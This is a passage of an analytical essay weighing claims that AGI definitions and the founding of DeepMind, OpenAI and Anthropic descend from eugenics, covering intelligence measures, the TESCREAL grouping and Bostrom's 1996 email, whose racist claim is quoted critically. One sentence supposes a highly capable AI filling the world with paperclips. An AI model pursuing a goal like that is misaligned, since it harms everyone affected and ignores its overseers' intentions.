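The resulting score is written Υ, the Greek letter upsilon. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million, so doing well in the simpler one counts as much as doing equally well in about a thousand of the more complex ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low score because it could only play chess, which is fairly complex and so carries little weight. A crude program that repeats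 whatever has brought it reward before would score higher, because it would get some reward in almost every environment.

The weights favour simplicity because Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be true, a principle known as Occam's razor. In their example from IQ tests, nearly everybody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but only the simpler one counts as correct on the test.

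The formula is based very little on g, although Legg and Hutter discuss Spearman's work and approve of the psychologist Arthur Jensen's view that intelligence is general and shows itself in all kinds of performance. They also quote Terman's definition of intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, but reject it because it only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". Their formula doesn't involve correlations or a population. Spearman's g describes how people differ, so there would be no g if everybody got the same marks on every test, however clever they all were, whereas Υ would have a value even for the only agent in existence. Legg and Hutter chose an absolute measure because an IQ only compares a person with other people.

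Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, trace the mathematics to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and to Hutter's work on an ideal learning machine. Neither belongs to the tradition of mental testing. Only the informal wording at the start and the emphasis on being good at many things came from psychology, which makes for a weak line of descent from eugenics.

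Another problem with the formula is that Υ can only be estimated, because no program can calculate K in general. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference between reasonable languages will be small. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It agrees that tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments is sensible, but argues that Occam's razor does not justify the weights.

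In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the formula credits an agent for reaching goals but not for judging whether they are worth reaching. A machine that was superb at filling the world with paperclips could therefore count as highly intelligent. One could instead regard the ability to question a goal as part of intelligence. Choosing between these views means deciding what kind of machine people ought to want. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite universal intelligence as an example of a wider failing, "presuming value-neutrality", in which researchers present such a decision as purely technical.

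### The 1994 statement and "Sparks of AGI"

A paper that Microsoft researchers released in March 2023 gives the critics firmer evidence. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and wrote that it showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence". They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 experts had signed in 1994.

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* that December, defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. The definition doesn't mention race or heredity. But the statement was a response to attacks on *The Bell Curve*, and it defended the book's claims about race, including the suggestion that average IQ differences between racial groups might be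 partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now reject that suggestion.

The linguist Emily Bender followed up the reference soon after the paper came out. She discusses it with Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, in an episode of their podcast (Hanna and Bender, 2023, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*). Bender had hoped to find psychologists explaining what was wrong with *The Bell Curve*, but found them defending it. She was particularly struck by the claim that IQ tests are not biased against Black Americans. In her view, the whole situation of taking such a test measures how comfortable someone is with the way white middle-class families talk.

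Hanna later recalled that the Microsoft researchers kept the reference until Bender objected to it on social media. Her recollection suggests that they cited the statement out of carelessness more than conviction, since people who admired its views on race would have had little reason to drop it. It also suggests how easily researchers can repeat a definition without considering its history. Legg and Hutter had quoted the same sentence in 2007 as a fairly mainstream view.

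Bender's other complaint doesn't depend on who wrote the definition. Bubeck and colleagues set GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, coding and much else, and took its success as a sign of intelligence. Bender says that a bar exam may be some evidence of whether a person can practise law, but that nobody had shown that it measures anything of interest in a language model. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it does.

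### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) borrows the most directly from human intelligence testing. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and his co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence tests.

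"A Definition of AGI" proposes a score to replace vague talk about AGI, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Psychologists built this hierarchy over decades by applying factor analysis to large collections of tests. General intelligence is at the top, above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, each of which covers many narrow ones. Most of the main intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the model to some degree.

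Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They divided each 10% among narrower abilities and supplied sample tasks rather than a fixed exam. The tasks include recalling a story after a delay, finding the path to the centre of a maze, and saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Anyone can try the tasks on a system, judge the answers and add up the points. The results for GPT-4 and for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, were as follows.

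| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

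The total score is less informative than the ten scores that make it up. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a serious brain injury in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also concede that other weights could be reasonable and that their examples assume English and a particular culture.

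Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends a good deal on which abilities a definition requires. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that four academics at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Virginia argued in *Nature* that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Someone who considers lasting memory essential will disagree, even if both sides agree on what the systems can do.

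Hanna and Bender (2025) devoted another episode to the new definition, and Bender summed up her view as "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist." The model is named partly after Raymond Cattell. Hanna read out an account of his ideas on race and of "Beyondism", a religion he invented that combined evolution with eugenics. He thanked well-known white supremacists in the preface to his book on Beyondism. John Carroll, another of the model's namesakes, signed the 1994 statement.

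These facts are damaging to Cattell in particular, but Hanna did not want the case to depend on biography. She said that the definition would be eugenic even if nobody involved had ever held such views, because it measures intelligence and ranks the results. In her view, measuring ten abilities does not change this if they are still added up into one number. This claim is much stronger than the one about Cattell, and harder to defend. The table ranks two computer programs, and a ranking that has nothing to do with heredity or who should have children can hardly be called eugenics.

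Bender's point about validity is a more serious objection to the definition itself. Psychologists validated their tests on people, which does not automatically make the tests valid for machines. A person who can recite a list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, because people have few other ways of doing it. A program might have stored the answer, or might use a method that fails as soon as the task changes slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest rewording the questions, which can catch a system that has memorised the answers but cannot show that "working memory" is a sensible name for what the machine is doing.

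### A general factor in machines

Some researchers have looked for g in AI systems. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that, among 591 language models scored on 12 tests, those good at one kind of task tended to be good at the others. A single factor explained much of this pattern, as it does in people, and larger models generally scored higher on it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this study and another from the same year found AI capabilities to be closely related to the amount of computing power used in training. A smaller study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, with 29 models and 27 tasks, found that three factors explained the results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

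Thomson's argument applies even more strongly here. A developer who spends ten times as much on training usually also gets more data, and the extra data contain more law, more chemistry and more jokes. Performance will then rise on most tests whether or not the model has any general ability. Many of the models compared in this way are also variants of a few originals, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise earlier work of this kind for "importing g into AI" and treating it as a cause, when it was already doubtful that g is a cause in people.

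Another reason not to read the factor as a measure of how general AI is is that factor analysis works on differences between systems' scores, so it cannot detect an ability that every system lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Tests given to models like these would show no variation in that ability, and the gap would not make the general factor look any weaker.

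In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Eva Szodorai describe AGI as something that would show up in the shared variation among AI systems' test scores, much as general intelligence does in people. But they conclude that the evidence so far points to "artificial achievement" and expertise rather than intelligence. A student who has seen every past paper may do very well in an exam, but you couldn't tell from the marks alone how that student would cope with a new subject.

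### Capability and human worth

Cave's case against the word "intelligence" goes back well before Binet, to Aristotle, who argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature and that men had more of it than women. European colonisers later gave their supposed mental superiority as a reason for ruling other peoples. "Intelligence" became a common English word around 1900, largely in connection with eugenics. Cave concludes that calling somebody intelligent is praise as well as description, and that for centuries this praise implied a claim to power.

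Intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Cave suspects that the concept still does harm in technology. He cites a 2015 study which found that academic fields whose members prize raw brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. He also suggests that affluent white men may fear superintelligent machines more than others do because their own position has long rested on a claim to superior intellect. Even if this guess about why some people worry is correct, it would not show that the worry is mistaken.

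One can accept all this history and still deny that measuring a capability ranks anyone's worth. A physiotherapist who measures patients' grip does not think less of those with weak hands. Health is also a thick concept, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, and doctors measure blood pressure without judging their patients' worth. Cave himself says that the misuse of the concept of intelligence does not discredit the whole science of measuring it, and he does not ask anyone to stop using the word.

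The reply is logically right, but Terman's generation had the same logic available and ignored it. Officials used scores to make decisions about schooling, immigration and sterilisation because the scores looked objective and many officials already favoured those decisions. Although nobody will lose the vote because GPT-5 scored 57%, a scale with a person at the top can still have implications for people. Under the scheme in *A Definition of AGI*, a profoundly deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing and so fall short of "general intelligence", which is absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that they designed the scale for machines. Even so, the example supports the critics' view that somebody had to decide which abilities a complete mind should have, and that other people might have decided differently.

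Many definitions of AGI are based on tasks rather than traits. OpenAI's charter, for example, uses economically valuable work. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test," which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee. None of these tests depends on g existing, and a machine could pass any of them by methods no human mind uses.

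Someone has to choose which tasks a definition of AGI counts, so counting tasks does not make it neutral. OpenAI's definition, for example, includes a parent's care for a child at home only if someone would pay for it. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, includes tasks without economic value but leaves out physical ones. It also grades systems by the percentage of skilled adults they can outperform. This brings back the comparison with a ranked population, a feature of IQ that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

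The evidence therefore supports the second premise well for *A Definition of AGI* but hardly at all for Wozniak's coffee test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey of definitions. They share many of the critics' concerns but name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is.

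## The TESCREAL grouping and the founding of the AGI companies

The critics' third premise is that seven overlapping movements, which Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL, carried eugenic ideas and the ambition to build a general intelligence into the companies that now pursue AGI. This is true only if the seven movements belong together and played a large part in the companies' founding.

### The seven movements

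The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Globaia supplies most of the dates and names below.

- Transhumanism, the belief in using technology to go beyond human limits, became an organised movement in the late 1980s. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make it more academically respectable.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and its members combined hopes of limitless growth and lifespan with a libertarian faith in free markets.
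- Singularitarianism is the belief that AI will improve itself until change becomes too fast for people to understand, an event known as the Singularity, and that people should help to bring it about. Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, expects it in 2045.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, comes from Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He imagined people merging with machines, spreading to the stars and eventually re-engineering space and time. The name goes back to Russian thinkers of the nineteenth century.
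- Rationalism here has little to do with Descartes. It is a community that formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study probability and common errors of judgement in order to reason better, and many have concluded that AI is the most important thing to reason about.
- Effective altruism, the attempt to do the most good by evidence and calculation, became an organised movement in Oxford around 2011 under William MacAskill and Toby Ord, with global poverty as its first concern.
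- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism later in that decade. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future, and therefore to preventing extinction.

The TESCREAL list mixes different kinds of thing. Singularitarianism combines a prediction with a recommendation, and longtermism is a moral view. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities that share a method, and their members disagree about the future. Fewer than seven of the movements are also separate and still active. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism, and Torres agrees that extropianism has mostly merged into its successors.

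### The grounds for grouping them

In Truthdig, Torres compares the seven ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow into one another until nobody can find the boundaries. The first four in the acronym have the clearest common origins. Torres treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, which the critics trace to eugenics through Julian Huxley. Rationalism is connected to them through its founder, Yudkowsky, who was an active extropian in the 1990s.

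Effective altruism fits the TESCREAL grouping less well. Much of it goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972, 37 years before the rationalist forum LessWrong existed, that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve famine. Torres's description of it as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics leaves out this earlier origin. Effective altruists did take their later concern with AI from the older movements.

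The overlap in membership is easier to document. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference site in Berkeley. In *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*, a podcast episode from December 2024, he describes a retreat he helped organise for about 80 people in 2021. He and his colleagues invited people they trusted and thought had a decent chance of being important to humanity's future. He estimates that at least three-quarters of those present would have seriously considered moving to be near a shared campus. This gives the critics good evidence that a single social world exists and that some of its members expect to help save everyone else.

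Gebru and Torres also say that all seven movements share a story in which technology leads either to paradise or to extinction, and discriminatory attitudes that they trace to the first eugenicists. They cite the movements' influence too. Jaiswal reports their estimate that current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, have put tens of billions of dollars into the group. This influence is a good reason to study the movements, but it doesn't show that they are one movement.

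Bostrom's many memberships helped prompt the acronym, and he fits it almost perfectly. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and took part in the extropians' mailing list, where he posted a racist message in 1996. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the singularitarian idea of runaway AI to a wide academic audience. He helped found longtermism, rationalists read him closely, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. His connection to cosmism is the weakest, and in the conversation that Truthdig published, Torres supports it only by saying that Bostrom is a close colleague of Goertzel's.

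Bostrom's ideas, as well as his contacts, connect transhumanism and longtermism. Torres points out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later widened the definition to include utilitarian ones, which concern the total value the future might hold. A central idea of longtermism therefore began within transhumanism, which is better evidence of a common tradition than shared offices are.

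Few other people fit so well. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote a founding paper of longtermism with MacAskill, and Globaia lists her under longtermism alone. Any set of movements will look more tightly knit to someone who starts from the best-connected person and works outwards than it does to an ordinary member.

### The "secular religion"

Torres was brought up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith and then embraced transhumanism, which filled what they call "a religion-shaped hole". They now describe the TESCREAL group as a secular religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026) sets out the parallels they see. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if its makers get it wrong. The Singularity resembles the Rapture, and an AI catastrophe resembles the last judgement. Believers hope to live for ever in a paradise without suffering,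 and people who die too early can have their bodies frozen so that they might be resurrected.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, agrees, and thinks this religion is more influential than most recognised ones. People in the group have also used the comparison against one another. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In April 2026, after a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, such as Yudkowsky, who had condemned the attack.

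Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, is not much troubled by the comparison to religion. Atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and if working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan is in favour of religion. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the critics' own language about millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, echoes a theological dispute of the early and mid twentieth century. That dispute was partly about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return only after a long golden age on earth.

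Neither the comparison nor its reversal helps anyone decide whether AI is dangerous, because a forecast can resemble a Bible story and still be right. It would matter whether believers hold their views regardless of the evidence, and the record on this is mixed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the Singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, and he once predicted it for 2025, a date that has passed. He now campaigns to stop it. Because he has reversed his main conclusion, he is not following a fixed creed, although he still believes that superhuman AI will decide humanity's future.

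Gebru also uses the religious claim to explain why people convert to these views. She had known Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, for a long time, and was dismayed when he began to warn of extinction in 2023. She attributes the change to a conversation with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether scientists adopt such views because they want to feel important. Bengio says he had to shorten his forecasts because ChatGPT was far more capable than he had expected by then. Calling his change of view a conversion doesn't address that reason, which is open to argument.

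### How the companies began

Gebru and Torres accept that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but Torres holds that the seven ideologies are "no less integral" to the race for AGI than profit. This causal claim is best tested against the early history of the AGI companies.

Gebru bases her "direct link" between AGI and eugenics on Goertzel. By the time of his 2007 book on AGI, he hoped to create "transhuman AGI", which would be more a successor to humanity than a tool for it. His cosmist manifesto came out three years later, so it cannot have inspired the book, although he had already been an extropian. The larger problem with the link is that Goertzel did not found any of the leading AGI companies. Gebru herself says he had little influence in her part of the field and that she had never needed to think about him much.

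Shane Legg, who gave AGI its name, connects Goertzel to the leading companies. He had worked for Goertzel's start-up Webmind around 2000, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer. According to Globaia, Hassabis secured Thiel's money at Thiel's mansion in California after that year's Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute ran the summit, and Thiel was one of the institute's main donors. Other early backers of DeepMind included Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was close to the rationalists.

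The critics' causal claim is most convincing in the case of DeepMind. In 2010 few ordinary investors wanted to back a company with no product and a goal that most scientists thought hopeless. A singularitarian conference and a handful of believers helped DeepMind get the funding it needed to start. However, Hassabis had come to AI through chess, computer games and brain research, and his investors may have funded his plan without inspiring it.

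OpenAI was founded in December 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Musk had read *Superintelligence* and was warning the public about AI. An email Altman sent him in May 2015, which became public years later in a lawsuit, showed both fear of AI and rivalry with Google. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

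Altman also gave the critics their best quotation when he wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Religion News Service quotes parts of this as evidence for Torres's view. Altman was teasing an opponent who would have been horrified to get the credit, but the remark fits the dates, and the joke only works if it is roughly true.

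Gebru sees a cycle in these events, in which people in the group warn of a coming apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company, and then start their own. Her main example is Musk, who she says signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and announced his company xAI the next day. The letter is dated 22 March, and he announced xAI in July. But he had registered the company on 9 March, before the letter appeared, so the real dates support her suspicion better than her version does. They suggest that Musk wanted control, though, which he could want without believing in a posthuman future.

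Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not giving enough attention to safety, and many had connections with the movement. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first rounds. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who is effective altruism's largest donor, invested much of the rest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz's money, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls it "essentially an EA company". Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term.

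| Company | Early money from people in or near the group | Later commercial money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Thiel, Tallinn and Musk, among other investors | Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million |
| OpenAI (2015) | Part of $1 billion in pledges, and $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and a reported $10 billion in 2023 |
| Anthropic (2021) | Most of the first $704 million | Amazon and Google promised up to $6 billion in 2023 |

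OpenAI received much less than its donors had pledged. It said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. On those figures, Open Philanthropy's grant was about a fifth of all donations, but only 0.3% of Microsoft's reported investment in 2023. The group's money mattered when the companies were small and might not have survived without it, but commercial investors paid for nearly all of the computers.

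Some of the financial links are much weaker than these. Globaia's list of "where the money went" includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to xAI. Open Philanthropy actually gave the money to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, before xAI existed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later became an adviser to xAI.

### Older and separate lines of descent

People wanted to build a general machine intelligence long before any of the seven movements took shape. Alan Turing asked whether machines could think in 1950, a year before Huxley first used the word "transhumanism" for his new religion. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers before long and that people should expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than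 any person could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The singularitarians took their central idea from Good, so on this point computing influenced transhumanism.

John McCarthy and three colleagues named the field of artificial intelligence in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The workshop took place in 1956, 32 years before the Extropy Institute opened.

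Gebru and Torres mention the Dartmouth proposal and say that grand promises led to repeated disappointments, after which researchers avoided the subject for decades. This history is broadly right, and it leaves much of their argument intact. By the 1990s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems. Transhumanists had not invented the original goal, but they revived it. They kept discussing it and were ready to fund it when Legg and Hassabis came along.

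Gebru also answers that people have found eugenic undertones in the work of McCarthy and others who named the field. If this is true, it would strengthen her general belief that AI has a eugenic past, but it would also make the seven movements less important, because the prejudice would have been in AI before any transhumanist arrived.

Today's systems rely on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others spent decades developing them in universities. Gebru says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was in the TESCREAL group. Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to persuade people like them to take superintelligence seriously. If so, the two men's most important work can have owed little to the group.

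According to Gebru, the two circles then merged. Ilya Sutskever is an example. As Hinton's student, he helped build the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, a result that convinced much of the industry that neural networks worked. Three years later he co-founded OpenAI, and Gebru now counts him as part of the group. In her account, the method came from the universities, and the group supplied the goal and some of the first money.

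By 2023 a company could pursue AGI without having roots in the TESCREAL ideologies. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and investors could see a market. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money from a hedge fund in Hangzhou, founded DeepSeek that year with AGI as its stated aim. Mark Zuckerberg announced the same aim for Meta in January 2024. Torres might reply that both men entered a race that others had started. That seems right, but it means the ideologies explain how the race began much better than why it continues.

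### Objections from inside and outside the group

Brennan concedes to the critics that the term TESCREAL can be useful to a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths, yet Brennan finds that both men assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant learning about American politics. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free speech and equal laws, and would need a name for these shared beliefs, such as "liberal democracy".

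Brennan accuses Torres of confusing what people believe with the premises of the arguments they take part in, and of writing as if anyone who held one of the seven TESCREAL views held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Members of these communities call it "getting off the crazy train" when someone stops following an argument to its stranger conclusions, and they do so at different points. One person works on preventing engineered pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Another accepts the danger from AI but denies that a huge population of people with poor lives could be better than a small one with good lives.

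Torres replied in 2026 that these disputes are family quarrels, which can be vicious although the relatives "share most everything else". Torres thinks that effective altruists and accelerationists differ about timing but share the final goal of a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Brennan partly agrees, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan also says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many AI safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal. One assumption on Brennan's list is that the future will become very strange very quickly. The internet did not have that effect, so if Brennan is right about Andreessen, the two sides do not share that assumption.

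Torres and Brennan disagree about whether transhumanists favour human extinction. Torres says they do, because even their best outcome ends with other beings in our place. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. The dispute depends on whether a computer copy with all of Brennan's memories and preferences would still be Brennan, an old philosophical question about personal identity that evidence of who attended which conferences cannot settle. Brennan would count the copy as survival, while Torres thinks it would be a different being that had replaced Brennan.

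Eli Sennesh and James Hughes attacked the grouping from the left. Their June 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, argues that the critics link people and institutions as a conspiracy theory does and present the result as the work of a Silicon Valley elite. Sennesh and Hughes share some of the critics' objections to the ideologies, and more of their objections to the billionaires. But they argue that the critics leave out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies, and that condemning all seven discourages the left from thinking about future technology. They were still contesting the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

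Hughes himself is evidence that transhumanism has a progressive wing. He calls himself a socialist feminist and runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004. In *Left Transhumanism*, he interviews a member of a transhumanist party who rejects the libertarian dream of leaving to build one's own society, arguing that nobody can opt out of collective responsibility for the future. The same member describes the party's leadership as libertarian and "a bit difficult". The progressive wing therefore doesn't seem to be in charge, and socialists did not supply DeepMind's early money.

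A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "conspiracy" was itself unfair. Cosmism was a stretch, the commenter wrote, but the other movements obviously overlapped, and nearly every label applied to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Putting people into a loose category they find unflattering is an ordinary political tactic. The commenter's view seems the better one, because a conspiracy theory alleges something secret, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on public writings, known memberships and reported investments.

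Habryka joked that in about ten years of working in this world he had never met a cosmist, yet was apparently great friends with them and plotting the future of AI by their side. The joke is fair, but it applies to only one letter of the acronym. He also said that there is "a meaningful thing here" and that he understands why people want a short name for it. His own name for it lists rationality, effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and AI safety, which keeps the last part of the acronym and drops the first four letters. He will not use TESCREAL because he thinks its inventors meant it as an attack.

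Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI and has no such place in the group, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account "is highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly discussion, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the concept is fairly new and that people are increasingly using it. Torres added that whether it is polemical "is in the eye of the beholder" and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and so often racist.

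This answers Lazar's complaint about tone but not his historical point, which has considerable support in the work of Turing, Good, McCarthy and Hinton. Torres has written an entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, still to appear in May 2026, which traces links between the group and all the leading AI companies. More links would strengthen a part of the case that is already strong, but to answer Lazar, Torres would have to show how much the other strands contributed and why the TESCREAL group mattered more.

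### Applying the label to a person

Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. A doctor who gives to malaria charities through an effective altruist website and worries about her great-grandchildren's climate could count as a TESCREAList under the looser definition. The stricter one requires endorsing at least four. Bostrom and Yudkowsky clearly meet it, but MacAskill, whom Torres also calls a TESCREAList, appears in Globaia's lists only under effective altruism and longtermism.

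The looser definition also makes it hard to predict much about a person's views from the label. It covers Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop AGI, and Altman, who is trying to build it. Torres also includes effective accelerationism, which arose partly to mock effective altruists and has no letter in the acronym. Someone who knows only that a person is a TESCREAList can guess that they think AGI is possible and extremely important, but not whether they would vote to ban it.

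*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) offers a more careful way to use the critics' findings. It borrows philosophers' distinction between a concept that nearly everybody accepts in general terms, such as justice, and the particular conceptions of it that different groups hold. Gebru and Torres attack ideas that belong to one conception of AI safety, which includes a view about AGI's place in human history and whether people should want it. Other conceptions are possible. For example, an engineer with no opinion about colonising space can still test whether an AI system stops when its operator tells it to.

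## Discriminatory attitudes on record, and what ancestry can prove

Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among the people trying to build AGI. Their evidence is mostly what prominent members of the TESCREAL movements have written, cited or tolerated. Some of it is as bad as they say, but some looks milder in the original documents.

### Nick Bostrom's 1996 email

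In 1996 Nick Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London who occasionally posted to the extropians' mailing list. During a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He said that, from what he had read, black people probably had a lower average IQ than humankind in general, but that he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He argued that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and illustrated this with a second sentence containing a racial slur.

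Torres found the email in 2022 and asked the other people in the thread, as well as Bostrom's long-time colleague Anders Sandberg, whether it was genuine. Sandberg then apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom released the message himself in *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023, before Torres had published anything about it. He called it disgusting, repudiated it completely, and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of writing it.

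Bostrom's apology addresses the slur much more clearly than the claim. He wrote that the email did not represent his views "then or now", although in 1996 he had said plainly what he thought. In the apology, he called it a "huge moral travesty" that unequal access to schooling, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He said he had no expertise on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that debate to others. He did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

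Torres replied later that month in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, arguing that it was hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believed white people to be more intelligent. The evidence doesn't go that far, because Bostrom declined to answer the question rather than answering yes. But an apology for a claim about race is an obvious opportunity to withdraw it, and Bostrom didn't clearly do so. People inside effective altruism noticed this too. The blogger titotal, in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, called the apology one of the worst they had ever seen and objected in particular to the digression on eugenics. Torres attributes the digression to the series of articles on longtermism and eugenics that they were already preparing.

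Torres quotes another participant on the list who wanted "the separation of the white and black races", and notes that some members objected to him and to Bostrom. In 1997 a group of extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in a pamphlet for new students that the average woman and the average minority student there were less intelligent and ambitious than their classmates.

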